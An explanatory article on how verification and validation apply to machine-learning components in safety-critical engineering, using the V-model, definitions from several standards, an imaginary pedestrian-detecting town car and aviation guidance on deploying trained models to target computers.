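# Verification and validation of machine-learning components: what testing covers in the V-model and what other methods add

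## Learned components, requirements and the V-model

Verification is checking that an item meets its stated requirements, and validation is checking that the item and the requirements themselves suit the intended use. In a 1984 article quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" Some fields define the terms differently, but these are the default meanings.

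A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system or component must do, and under which conditions. Engineers have decades of practice in using requirements to check software that programmers wrote rule by rule. This practice suits learned components less well. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data.

An imaginary car for use in town will serve as an example. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, a learned component detects pedestrians in the images, and ordinary software applies the brakes when the car is about to hit one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a similar open-source emergency-braking system, and presents the whole argument for its safety. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its operating domain (the conditions in which a system is meant to work) is much easier than a town,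 with country roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian.

### From examples to a trained model

Developers of a learned component start by collecting examples. For a pedestrian detector, these are images of roads with and without people. Borg and colleagues made theirs in the simulator. Each of eight human figures walked or ran through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, for a total of 4,928 scenarios. The simulated camera took ten images a second.

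Each example needs a label that records the correct output. Here the label is a rectangle around the pedestrian. The team's rules require the rectangle to contain the whole person and to be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest rectangle that does. A script can calculate the rectangles for simulated images, because the simulator has a record of which pixels belong to the pedestrian. People usually have to draw them by hand on photographs of real streets.

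The developers also choose the form of a mathematical function f(x, w) that takes an image x and returns rectangles. The weights w are adjustable numbers, and a typical image model has millions of them. SMIRK uses a design called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which divides the image into a grid. For each cell, it predicts rectangles, a confidence score for each and the kind of object inside. Where several rectangles cover nearly the same area, the program drops the surplus ones.

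Training is the search for good weights. A training program runs the function on the examples, compares each output with its label y, and computes an error, the loss ℓ. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over. What it is trying to make small is the average loss over all n examples:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ )

When further rounds of training no longer improve the model, the developers stop and freeze the weights. The result is the trained model, a function that changes only if someone trains it again.

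A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence of quality, since a model with millions of weights can fit the peculiarities of the images it was trained on. Developers therefore measure the model on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. Borg and colleagues made three sets: development data for building the model, internal test data for the developers' own checks, and verification data for an independent test before release. They also used different human figures for development and verification. The development data contained men in casual and business clothes and women in business casual, while the verification data contained women in business clothes, children and male construction workers. The images were so similar that using the same figures in every set would have made the final test too easy.

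SMIRK also shows how this differs from writing code to a specification, because it contains both a learned detector and conventional code. After the detector reports a pedestrian, the conventional code applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly. A reviewer can read the code for that rule and decide whether it is right. The developers wrote no comparable code for what a pedestrian looks like. If the detector misses children in raincoats, they have no faulty line to correct, so they add data or change the training. This produces new weights, which may also change how the detector responds to adults in dry weather.

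Much of what a programmer would have put into the code therefore has to go into the choice of examples. Borg and colleagues wrote twenty requirements for the data alone. For instance, the images had to show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres and at every speed from standing still to running at 15 km/h. A matrix in their safety documents links these data requirements to the detector requirements they support.

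### The V, from needs to acceptance

The V-model is a diagram of product development. Time runs from left to right, and the vertical axis runs from the whole system at the top to single components at the bottom.

The upper left of the V holds the needs, in the words of the people who have them. Drivers and town residents want fewer pedestrians hurt, without cars braking hard for shadows. One step down, engineers turn these needs into system requirements that someone can check. In the design step, they divide the system into the camera, the detector, the software that decides when to brake, and the brakes. *Management Issues in Systems Engineering*, a NASA text by Shishko and Chamberlain, calls this successive refinement, a divide-and-conquer strategy in which engineers keep splitting a complex system until the pieces are simple enough to handle. Each piece then gets its own component requirements.

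Implementation sits at the bottom of the V. For most parts this means writing code or building hardware, but for the detector it means gathering data and training. Testing starts here because there is no detector to run until it has been trained.

The right side of the V goes back up through four levels of testing. In the component test, engineers run each part alone. In the integration test, they join the parts and check that the parts work together. The system test covers the complete car. In the acceptance test, at the top, customers or users decide whether the car meets their needs.

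Kneuper (2018) explains in *Die geschichtliche Entwicklung des V-Modells* that in most versions of the V-model, each stage on the left has exactly one partner on the right, where engineers check the finished work against what the left-hand stage specified. Component requirements pair with the component test, and system requirements with the system test. An engineer who writes a requirement therefore knows from the start at which stage a colleague will have to produce evidence for it, and a requirement that nobody could check tends to be noticed early.

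Kneuper also points out that V-shaped models include a check of the end product against the customer's original requirements, but most include no check of whether those requirements were right. Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues describe an exception in *Vee Life Cycle Model*, an article in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK). An upward arrow on their diagram stands for "in-process validation", in which engineers go back to the users throughout development with what they have so far. Their version also schedules a review of the system requirements before detailed design begins. The choice of version matters for a learned component because its data and requirements can contain serious mistakes long before there is a model to test.

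The V-model also allows teams to repeat its stages. Borg and colleagues worked iteratively, modifying the system and checking it again when their checks exposed a limitation.

### Origins and present use

Kneuper finds the idea of pairing construction with checking in a model that Herbert Benington presented in 1956, and credits Boehm with first drawing it as a V in 1979. Engineers of technical systems, especially safety-critical ones, soon adopted the V. It let them put the whole system at the top and the software lower down, showing where the software's requirements came from and where the finished software was integrated into the system.

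Two more formal versions followed, one in Germany and one in the United States. In Germany, IABG developed a process standard for the armed forces and the defence ministry, with a prototype in 1989. The V in its name, V-Modell, at first stood for *Vorgehensmodell*, German for "process model", although the part on software did have the V shape. The standard became binding for armed forces projects in 1991 and for federal administration projects in 1992, and was revised in 1997. Its 2005 successor, V-Modell XT, is so adjustable that, in Kneuper's judgement, some projects using it keep only a hint of the V. In the United States, Kevin Forsberg and Harold Mooz presented a "Vee" for systems engineering in 1991. SEBoK's *Vee (V) Model (glossary)* (2024) still gives their definition, which runs from user needs on the upper left to a "User-validated system" on the upper right.

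Agile methods, which work in short cycles and allow requirements to change in each, have largely replaced the V-model in office and business software, but it is still used for technical systems. Kneuper reports that many standards for functional safety, which deals with harm from malfunctioning control systems, require or at least presuppose a V-shaped process, and gives IEC 61508 as an example. German public bodies sometimes prescribe V-Modell XT in their contracts. The software vendor Projektron (2025) lists version 2.3 as the current one.

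It is less clear whether the V-model suits products with learned components, because training is experimental and developers often cannot predict what accuracy they will reach. Wu (2024), in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, interviewed eleven practitioners from nine companies. They expected the V-model to require extra effort, but its clear boundaries between system, subsystem and component were relevant to problems they had met, such as nobody being responsible for testing the whole system. The sample was small and came from Wu's professional contacts, and the study collected opinions about the model rather than measuring projects that had used it. The findings support using the V-model to divide responsibility, but they do not show whether the resulting products are safer.

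### Three requirements for the town car

The imaginary car's operating domain is town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and under street lighting, in dry weather and in rain. The table gives one requirement for each level.

| Level | Requirement | Place on the left side | Partner on the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car shall stop before it reaches a pedestrian who comes into view in its path 40 m or more ahead. | System requirements, near the top | System test |
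| Braking system | The braking system shall apply full braking within 0.3 s once a collision with a pedestrian is less than 2 s away, and shall not start emergency braking otherwise. | Design, halfway down | Integration |
| Detector | The detector shall miss at most 7% of the pedestrians on or near the road within 50 m, counted over single images. | Component requirements, just above the tip | Component test |

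The detector's two figures come from Borg and colleagues. The others are illustrative but consistent with one another. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second, so two seconds before a collision it is about 28 metres from the pedestrian. It travels about 4 metres during the permitted delay of 0.3 seconds. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it then needs just over 19 metres to brake, and stops about 4 metres short of the pedestrian. SMIRK's threshold is four seconds, which at 50 km/h would mean braking for people 56 metres away, many of whom would be out of the road in time.

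A pedestrian who comes into view at 40 metres is on camera for nearly 0.9 seconds before the car reaches the 28-metre mark. At ten images a second, the detector has about eight chances to detect the pedestrian in that time. A miss rate of 7 percent for single images can therefore be tolerable in a system that must hardly ever miss a person altogether.

How much the repeated chances help depends on whether misses are independent or clustered. Borg and colleagues added a requirement that in 99 percent of runs of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7 percent miss rate would pass in only about 96 percent of runs, so it could meet the first requirement and fail the second. Real misses also tend to cluster, because a person in a dark coat who is missed in one image looks much the same a tenth of a second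 later.

The second half of the braking-system requirement, the ban on braking without cause, also needs a matching requirement for the detector. SMIRK includes one, which limits how often the detector may report a pedestrian where there is none. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but, as Borg and colleagues note, has no chance to counteract emergency braking that the system starts by mistake.

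The need for fewer injured pedestrians sits above all three requirements, and its counterpart on the right side of the V is acceptance. Suppose a child runs out between parked cars 12 metres ahead. At 50 km/h no braking system can stop the car in time, and the vehicle requirement, which begins at 40 metres, does not cover the case. The car could pass verification against every requirement in the table and still hit the child at a speed that none of them limits. Validation includes deciding whether the vehicle requirement should also set a maximum impact speed for such cases. Engineers can decide this on the left side of the V, before anyone has trained a detector.

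## How verification and validation are defined in different fields

Before the town car is built, engineers may check its requirements and decide that they need to include a maximum impact speed. In aircraft development, this check is called validation. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, reviewing safety requirements for correctness and completeness counts as verification. Both uses are correct by their own field's standards. The fields differ in what they check, what they check it against, and when.

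### Systems engineering

Many industries take their definitions from ISO 9000, the vocabulary standard for quality management. Electropedia's *verification* (2024), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, repeats the ISO 9000 definition of verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The evidence can come from an inspection, an alternative calculation or a review of documents, so verification in this sense does not require running the system.

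Electropedia's *validation* (2024) gives the same definition but changes its object to "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". The conditions of use can be real or simulated. ERA's *Validation*, a glossary page of the European Union's railway agency, gives identical wording from the railway quality standard ISO 22163.

The two definitions are easy to confuse because both refer to requirements, so SEBoK adds a word to each. *Verification (glossary)* refers to "(system)" requirements, and *Validation (glossary)* refers to "(stakeholder)" requirements, meaning the needs that customers and users have stated and agreed. For the town car, the 0.3-second limit is a system requirement, while the wish for fewer injured pedestrians comes from the stakeholders.

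ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the standard for system life-cycle processes, describes verification and validation as sets of activities. SEBoK's *System Verification* explains that verification has a wider scope here because engineers compare the item with its architecture and design as well as its requirements. If a mechanic mounts a car's camera ten centimetres lower than the drawing shows, that is a verification finding even if the car still meets every requirement. Validation under 15288 means gaining confidence that the system can achieve its intended use and goals in its operational environment.

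### Software

IEEE 1012 is the main standard for verifying and validating software. Squoring, a software tool vendor, gives an older wording in its glossary that defines verification as checking whether the products of a development phase satisfy the conditions set at the start of that phase. The US Department of Energy's website quotes the 2004 edition, whose definition also covers compliance with standards and conventions, and the criteria for starting the next activity.

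According to SEBoK's glossary, validation in the 2004 edition requires software to satisfy the system requirements allocated to it, solve the right problem, and satisfy its intended use and user needs. The first condition overlaps with what systems engineers call verification. Evidence for that condition is due at the end of each life-cycle activity, so validation starts long before the customer sees a finished product.

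Squoring's glossary also has a much narrower sense of verification, the formal proof that a program is correct. Neural network researchers often use the word this way. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht et al., 2021), a survey of safety methods, describes its chapter on verification as dealing with attempts to reach formal verification. When a paper calls a network "verified", it may therefore mean that someone has proved one mathematical property of the network, which is a much smaller claim than that the network meets all its requirements.

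DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, uses definitions close to the older IEEE wording. Verification means evaluating a process's outputs for correctness and consistency with its inputs and the applicable standards. It comprises reviews, analyses and tests. According to the standard, verification is not simply testing, because testing in general cannot show the absence of errors. Reviewers read the requirements, design, code and test procedures. Validation means deciding whether the requirements are correct and complete. This is mostly the system engineers' job, so a software team that does a great deal of verification can still do very little validation.

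### Aircraft systems and road vehicles

Those system engineers follow ARP4754, a guideline for developing civil aircraft and their systems. Validation means determining that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification means evaluating whether the implementation meets them. Validation therefore belongs on the left of the V, at each level where engineers write requirements. They validate the requirements by tracing every one to its source, analysing it, building models, running experiments, and comparing the new system with similar ones already in service. Verification of the finished product belongs on the right. A flight test is mostly verification, even though it takes place in real conditions with a real crew.

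By contrast, FAME's *Safety validation* (2024), an entry in a taxonomy for automated driving, reports that ISO 26262 defines safety validation as assurance, based on examination and tests, that the safety goals are adequate and that the product achieves them with sufficient integrity. A safety goal is a top-level safety requirement for the vehicle, which engineers derive from a hazard analysis. One goal for the town car might be that it never brakes hard without cause in moving traffic. Safety validation concerns the integrated vehicle because engineers can't see how the brakes, the road and the driver's reactions combine at any earlier stage.

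This definition covers two checks that ARP4754 keeps apart, a requirements check on whether the goals are adequate and a product check on whether the car achieves them. ISO 26262 uses "verification" for checks at all earlier stages, including reviews of the hazard analysis and the safety requirements. A "validation report" from an aircraft supplier can therefore predate any code, while one from a car maker normally describes work on a complete vehicle.

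### Chips and simulations

Chip designers use "verification" for checks made before a chip is manufactured and "validation" for checks made afterwards. Verification means checking the chip's description, written in a hardware language, against the specification. Engineers simulate the design with many inputs, load it onto reprogrammable hardware, and prove that successive versions of it are equivalent. In post-silicon validation, they run the first manufactured chips in the laboratory at full speed with real software.

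In both stages, engineers mostly look for departures from the specification, so much of post-silicon validation would be verification under ISO 9000. The stages have different names for practical reasons. Before manufacture, engineers can inspect every signal, but simulation is very slow. The real chip runs at full speed, but engineers can't inspect most of its signals, and correcting a fault can mean making the chip again.

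In modeling and simulation, verification checks that a program correctly implements the model its developers intended. Validation checks how closely that model represents the real world for its intended purpose. *A Verification Framework for Component Based Modeling and Simulation* (Mahmood, 2013) focuses on verification, with methods for establishing whether a simulation assembled from ready-made components, such as a model of field artillery, is correct with respect to its requirements specification. An artillery simulation could pass this check and still overestimate how far shells travel if the specification contained the wrong figures for air resistance.

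### Machine learning

Machine-learning developers usually divide their examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They fit the weights on the training set. They then use the validation set to choose between models of different sizes, to decide when to stop training, or to set the confidence score above which the detector reports a pedestrian. If L(m) is the average loss of candidate m on the validation set, the choice is:

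chosen model = the m with the smallest L(m)

In machine learning, "validation" is a step in building a model, in which developers compare candidate models with one another. They can do this without a written requirement or a description of the intended use. They then use the test set to measure the model they chose.

Cross-validation is a variant used when examples are scarce. Developers divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and measure on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been used once for measurement. Kanal (2019), in *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation from the US Software Engineering Institute, includes it among approaches to verifying and validating AI and describes it as easy, well understood and great for non-critical systems. The average of the five results estimates how well a training method works on data of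 the same kind, but each result belongs to a different trained model, and the model installed in the car may not be one of those five.

### The definitions side by side

The table puts the fields next to one another. Its entries describe typical practice, and individual projects vary.

| Field | Verification compares | Validation compares | Stage | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems engineering (ISO 9000, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288) | An item with its system requirements, architecture and design | The system with stakeholders' requirements for the intended use | Both across the life cycle | Inspection, calculation, document review, tests, trials in real or simulated use |
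| Software (IEEE 1012) | The products of each activity with requirements and standards | The software with allocated system requirements, the problem and users' needs | Both at each life-cycle activity | Reviews, analyses, tests |
| Airborne software (DO-178C) | The outputs of each process with its inputs and standards | Requirements with what the system needs, mostly outside the software team | Verification from the first requirements to the finished code | Reviews, analyses, tests |
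| Aircraft systems (ARP4754) | The implementation with its requirements | Requirements with their sources, for correctness and completeness | Validation mainly on the left of the V, verification mainly on the right | Tracing, analysis, modelling, tests, comparison with earlier systems |
| Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | Each work product, safety requirements included, with what came before it | Safety goals with the hazards, and the integrated vehicle with the goals | Verification at every stage, safety validation at the top right | Reviews, analyses, simulation and tests, then vehicle trials |
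| Chip design | The design description with the specification | The first chips with the specification and real software | Before and after manufacture | Simulation and proof, then laboratory runs |
| Simulation | The program with the intended model | The model's results with the real world | While building the model, and before relying on it | Code checks and proof, then comparison with measurements |
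| Machine learning | Often a network with one mathematical property | Candidate models with one another | Verification after training, validation during development | Proof, then scoring on examples |

### One test and one road trial

Suppose the town car's engineers run the finished detector on photographs of real streets that they kept out of training. The photographs show 2,000 pedestrians within 50 metres, and the detector misses 124 of them, or 6.2 percent. The requirement allows 7 percent.

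A systems engineer calls this test verification of a component. A car engineer working to ISO 26262 does too, because the test doesn't involve a vehicle. Under DO-178C, it is a test, which is one method of verification. An engineer working to the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 could classify the same result as validation, because the miss rate is a requirement that the system designers allocated to software. Under ARP4754, the test is verification if the 7 percent figure is already settled. If engineers ran an early detector on the photographs to find out whether 7 percent was sensible, the run would be part of validating the requirement.

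A machine-learning developer names the photographs according to how the team uses the 6.2 percent, which is calculated the same way in either case. They are a validation set if the team uses the figure to choose this detector over another, and a test set if the choice was already final.

Now suppose the complete car spends three months in town with a trained driver at the wheel. A systems engineer calls this validation if the engineers ask whether the car meets the needs of drivers and residents, and verification if they measure whether it stops for pedestrians who come into view at 40 metres. The location does not determine which it is, since ISO 9000 allows validation under simulated conditions and does not prohibit verifying a requirement outdoors. A car engineer calls the parts of the trial that concern the safety goals safety validation. An aircraft engineer would class the nearest equivalent,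 a series of test flights, mainly as verification.

The chip designers who supplied the camera's processor might count the drives as part of its post-silicon validation. The simulator team could use recordings from the trial to validate the simulator by checking whether simulated streets produce similar detections. Machine-learning developers would probably call the drives a field test and keep "validation" for the earlier choice between models.

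Rohe, Margreiter and Mörtl (2025), in *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, call such drives "ground truth tests" and class them as system tests. They studied a service that finds free parking spaces using the ultrasonic sensors of passing cars. Test drivers record the street on video, engineers label the spaces in the recording, and the labels serve as the reference for scoring the service. The researchers regard testing as a tool for both verification and validation, depending on the stage of development. The main measure is how often the service reports a space where no one can park. Comparing that rate with a stated limit would be verification, while asking drivers whether the service saves them time would be validation.

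### A validation score mistaken for fitness for use

The machine-learning sense of "validation" causes the most trouble when a result passes from one team to another. If the detector team reports "validation miss rate: 5.9%", a safety engineer may take this to mean that someone has validated the detector, see that the figure is below 7 percent, and check the component off.

The number may not even show that the detector meets its own requirement. Suppose the team trained twenty candidates, each with a true miss rate of 7.5 percent, and scored each on photographs showing 1,000 pedestrians. Chance alone spreads the scores around 7.5 percent, with a standard deviation of

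√(0.075 × 0.925 / 1000) ≈ 0.0083

or about 0.8 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the best of twenty lies on average about 1.9 standard deviations below the true rate, so the winner scores about 5.9 percent. It has the same 7.5 percent miss rate as the rest, and it fails the requirement. In practice, candidates scored on the same photographs share many of their mistakes, so the distortion is usually smaller. It still favours the winner, and a fresh test set removes it.

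A fair score of 5.9 percent on fresh photographs would support the component requirement, but showing fitness for use needs further evidence. The score is measured on single images, without the brakes, the driver or the decision about when to stop. Houben and colleagues also explain that machine learning usually assumes a model meets the same conditions in use as in training. Driving breaks this assumption, they write, when the weather or the camera setup changes.

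The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this clash of terms in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), its draft guidance for makers of medical devices. FDA notes that the AI community often uses "validation" for data curation or model tuning, whereas the device regulations use it for objective evidence that a device can consistently fulfil the requirements for a specific intended use. It advises companies to avoid the AI community's usage in their applications. The draft calls training, tuning and the evaluation of tuning "development", and reserves "test data" for data used in verification and validation.

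The difference affects what a company has to produce, because the regulation that the draft quotes requires design validation to include tests of production units under actual or simulated conditions of use. A score from model selection cannot replace these tests. FDA has since issued a rule, effective 2 February 2026, that replaces most of the regulation's text with the quality standard ISO 13485 to align it with international practice. FDA considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar.

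Conversely, a safety engineer who asks the developers for "the validation data" to use in an independent final test may receive the same photographs the developers had used to choose the model. Borg and colleagues avoided this confusion by calling their final test set "verification data".

### Whether AI changes the definitions

Pullum argues in the SEBoK article *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* that the high-level definitions stay the same. She treats the learned component as a subsystem, which engineers verify and validate, along with its interfaces, as they would any other. The difficulties she describes concern methods. Engineers in a survey she cites named the lack of clear criteria for correct outputs, the impossibility of perfect accuracy, uncertain behaviour on untested data, and the strong dependence of behaviour on the training data. She also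 holds that the data need their own verification and validation.

Kanal repeats the ISO 9000 definitions but remarks that the verification and validation of AI still need "some definitional work". His slides also cover an earlier period, when AI often meant expert systems, programs that reasoned with rules written by people. Verification then meant checking that the data and logic were internally consistent, for instance by looking for redundant rules, and validation meant checking that the program worked as a problem solver. This kind of verification is of little use for a trained detector, which has no written rules to compare.

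A stronger reason to doubt that the old definitions are enough is that labelled photographs replace written rules for recognising a pedestrian, so they partly serve as a specification. If they are the specification, then scoring the detector on more of them is verification. But the photographs are also samples of the streets where the car will drive, so the same score also seems to measure how well the detector would work in real use, which is validation. On this view, a single test on one set of photographs is both verification and validation, and there is no longer a reason to distinguish them.

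Examples cannot be the whole specification, however. A program that merely stored every labelled photograph and returned its label would satisfy such a specification perfectly, and would fail on the next street. What the developers want is a detector that works on images nobody has collected yet, and they can say so in a requirement. Consider two versions for the town car:

- The detector shall miss at most 7 percent of the labelled pedestrians in data set D.
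- The detector shall miss at most 7 percent of the pedestrians on or near the road within 50 metres, in town streets under the stated light and weather.

With the first version, the score on D fully determines whether the component passes verification, and validation covers whether D resembles the town. With the second, the score is only evidence for verification, and it is weak evidence if D is unrepresentative. Validation then means checking whether 7 percent and 50 metres are the right figures. The wording of the requirement changes which questions belong to each activity, but verification and validation remain distinct in both versions. Pullum's position therefore holds as long as engineers write requirements about the world and state what each data set is for.

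The labels are harder to fit into these definitions. If the requirement leaves open whether a child on a scooter, a person in a wheelchair or a cyclist pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, the people who draw the rectangles decide, perhaps without noticing, and their habits become part of the requirement. If they leave out wheelchair users, a detector that ignores them could agree with every label and pass verification. Under the definitions this is still a validation failure, but engineers can find it only by comparing the labels with the needs of people on the street.

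## Why a test needs something that runs, and when a learned component first runs

If the labelling rules for the town car's photographs leave out wheelchair users, a colleague can notice the omission by reading the rules, months before there is a detector. Testing cannot find it at that stage, because a test means running an item under stated conditions and comparing what it does with the expected result, and labelling rules cannot be run.

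Most of what engineers produce on the left side of the V can't be run. They can read a list of needs, a system requirement or an architecture drawing, check these against one another and calculate from them, but they can't give them an image and get an output. The trained model, at the tip of the V, is the first item built for the car that takes in an image and returns rectangles around pedestrians. Component testing therefore starts there, and engineers who want to find earlier faults before training have to use review or analysis.

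In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) retells a case that Nancy Leveson described forty years earlier. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure. The programmers thought the term meant values in the software, such as the setting of the valve that let in the catalyst. A fault occurred just after the program had opened that valve further, and the reactor overheated. A test based on the programmers' reading would have passed. The misunderstanding was already in the requirement, and someone could have found it there by asking both groups what the words meant.

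Testing begins at the tip of the V, but verification and test planning begin earlier. Wu describes the left-side checks as making sure that requirements, design and user scenarios are consistent with one another. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) places the requirements for verification and validation in the requirements phase. It recommends that a separate team write its own data requirements for this purpose and collect its own data. Such a team may therefore collect the photographs for the town car's component test before the detector is built.

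The model runs earlier than this, first with random weights and then throughout training, as the training program compares its outputs with the labels. Each comparison meets the literal definition of a test, but the program then uses the result to change the weights, so the version that produced the result no longer exists. Engineers can accept or reject the detector only once the developers freeze its weights.

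### The trained model alone and in larger assemblies

Engineers first test the finished detector at the tip of the V, and it runs again in every later test, as part of a larger assembly each time. In the integration test, for example, engineers can check whether its rectangles reach the braking software early enough to meet the 0.3-second limit.

All these tests use the same weights, but engineers judge something different in each. If the complete car hits a dummy in the system test, the cause may be the detector, the brakes or the connection between them. If the car stops, the detector may still miss more than 7 percent of pedestrians in single images, because it had several chances to detect the dummy.

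One of Wu's interviewees described a fault that could appear only when the model ran as part of a larger assembly. The team had planned to run its model when a user finished a sentence and clicked "save". The results were so good that the team changed the requirement and ran the model after every new word. Requests rose sharply on launch day, and several engineers had to investigate. Measuring the model's accuracy could not have predicted the fault, which lay in how often the rest of the product called the model. The interviewee agreed that the team could have avoided the problem by writing down and reviewing the alternatives in the design document.

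Evidence from one level can still support a claim at another. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from aviation, rail and the car industry, states that system-level checks can help verify the component, and vice versa. It also allows developers to use as evidence any checks made on the model before its implementation, provided they show that the results still hold afterwards.

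### What engineers can run before the tip

One exception to the rule that nothing on the left side runs is an executable specification, a requirement written in a notation that a computer can execute. Suppose the town car's engineers turn the braking requirement into a short program that brakes whenever a collision is less than 2 seconds away. They feed it invented positions in place of a detector's output. A car approaches a standing pedestrian at 50 km/h on a wet road, and at 28 metres the program orders full braking, as intended. But as the car slows, it needs more time to cover the remaining distance. At about 9 km/h, with 5 metres to go, the collision is 2 seconds away again, and the program releases the brakes.

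The requirement specifies when braking must start but not when it may end. The engineers found this gap by testing the braking rule, without a camera, a detector or a car. They learned nothing about whether the car will recognise a pedestrian.

Model-based design is another exception. Engineers draw the braking logic as a diagram of states and calculations, simulate the diagram, and use a tool to generate code from it. The simulation tests the design, but the generated code still needs its own tests on the car's computer. This works for braking because people can state its rules. A diagram of the detector would show the network's layers, but without trained weights it could not tell a pedestrian from a lamp post.

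A prototype comes closer to a test of the learned component. Shaw writes that engineers in most fields build prototypes to answer particular questions quickly. Aircraft designers, for example, used to put a balsa model of a fuselage in a wind tunnel to study its aerodynamics, and they never turned the model into a product. For a learned component, the prototype is an early model trained on a small amount of data. The National Academies include this exploratory training in the requirements phase. Developers use it to draw a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples.

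Suppose the town car's developers train one prototype on 5,000 labelled pedestrians and another on 10,000, and measure miss rates of 20 and 14 percent. If each further doubling of the data also cuts the miss rate by 30 percent, they can expect 9.8 percent with 20,000 pedestrians and 6.9 percent with 40,000. They now have a reason to think 7 percent is attainable, and an estimate of how much data it will take. They can also decide whether to pay for more data or accept a weaker detector and compensate for it elsewhere in the car, a trade-off the National Academies describe.

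These runs test whether the requirement is feasible and whether the data plan is large enough. They don't verify the detector that goes into the car, because that detector will have different weights.

### Data in place of detailed requirements

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers refine requirements until a programmer can write code directly from them. The braking requirement might become a line such as "divide the distance by the closing speed, and if the result is below 2.0, set the brake command to 1".

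The detector has no written requirement at this level of detail. The level below "miss at most 7 percent of the pedestrians" consists of the photographs, their labels, the form of the network and the loss. A training program uses these to compute the weights in a single optimisation, which replaces the separate steps of design and programming.

The National Academies conclude that the specification for each learned component is a set of training examples. Delseny and colleagues write, more cautiously, that the data "could be considered as detailed requirements". They say the same of the model's structure, its weights and the settings that control training.

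The National Academies point out that a specification made of examples is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. Engineers who rely on the detector for images outside the training set have to assume that it behaves smoothly, so that an image between two training images gets an answer between their labels. Some learning algorithms do not easily meet this assumption.

Engineers can still write requirements for the training examples. The National Academies propose a catalogue of scenarios that states the amount of training data and the kinds of variation needed for each. The entry for rain at night might require 3,000 pedestrians of different heights, in light and dark coats, at distances up to 50 metres. Each scenario can also have its own accuracy target. Separate targets matter because training usually minimises the average loss, which tends to favour accuracy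 on common cases over rare ones. If one pedestrian in ten appears in rain, a detector that misses 5 percent of pedestrians in dry weather and 25 percent in rain has an overall miss rate of only 7 percent.

If data serve as a specification, changing the data changes the product, even when nobody touches the code. Shaw warns of this with an example from conventional software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file, which caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. According to her paraphrase of the company's initial analysis, CrowdStrike had validated the code in February and released only data that night. For the town car, new photographs mean that the developers have to retrain the component and repeat the component test.

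How thoroughly developers need to check the data before training depends on how strong the later checks are. Delseny and colleagues suggest that developers could relax some intermediate steps if a formal proof at the end covered all the top-level requirements, but should put more work into them if the final verification is weak. According to the National Academies, mathematical methods do not yet scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. By Delseny and colleagues' reasoning, this is a reason to check the data thoroughly before training.

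### Two Vs in a row

A detector's component test usually runs on the developers' server, inside the software they used for training. The town car has a much smaller processor, so someone has to convert the model to run on it. The converted version is a new program that may produce slightly different outputs.

Draft guidance for civil aviation deals with this by placing two Vs side by side to form a W. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing the guidance together, as ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) explain the process in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. In the first V, developers specify the function, train a model, and verify properties such as accuracy, robustness and the ability to generalise. In the second V, engineers implement the model on the aircraft's computer and verify that the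 implementation is faithful to the trained model.

A document called the model description connects the two Vs. It records the network's operations, its weights and the order in which data flow through the operations. It leaves out anything used only for training, such as the loss. The learned component therefore has two first runs, one on the training computer and one on the target computer. A test result from the training computer does not automatically apply to the target.

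Rounding is one reason the answers can differ. Many models calculate with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. In this format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction first and then adding the 1 gives 1. A network performs many additions, and the target computer may do them in a different order or with lower-precision numbers.

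### Measuring whether the copy is faithful

Aviation practice requires engineers to verify software on the target computer unless they can show that results from another computer remain valid. They could repeat every check of the first V on the target. They could also reproduce the training software's arithmetic bit for bit, but this takes a great deal of work and only works for one version of that software. Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, propose a method between these extremes.

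They say that a target model preserves the semantics of the trained model if it implements the model description and still stays within every error limit that the trained model met. To show this, developers leave a margin in the first V, and engineers show in the second that the conversion uses up no more than that margin. If f is the true value, f₁ the trained model's answer and f₂ the target model's answer, then for the largest error over all samples:

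max |f₂ − f| ≤ max |f₁ − f| + max |f₂ − f₁|

The team tried this on two small models for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 inputs over 16 time steps, and the other calculates the loads on the aircraft. They used 4,288 test samples for the weight model and 2,000 for the load model.

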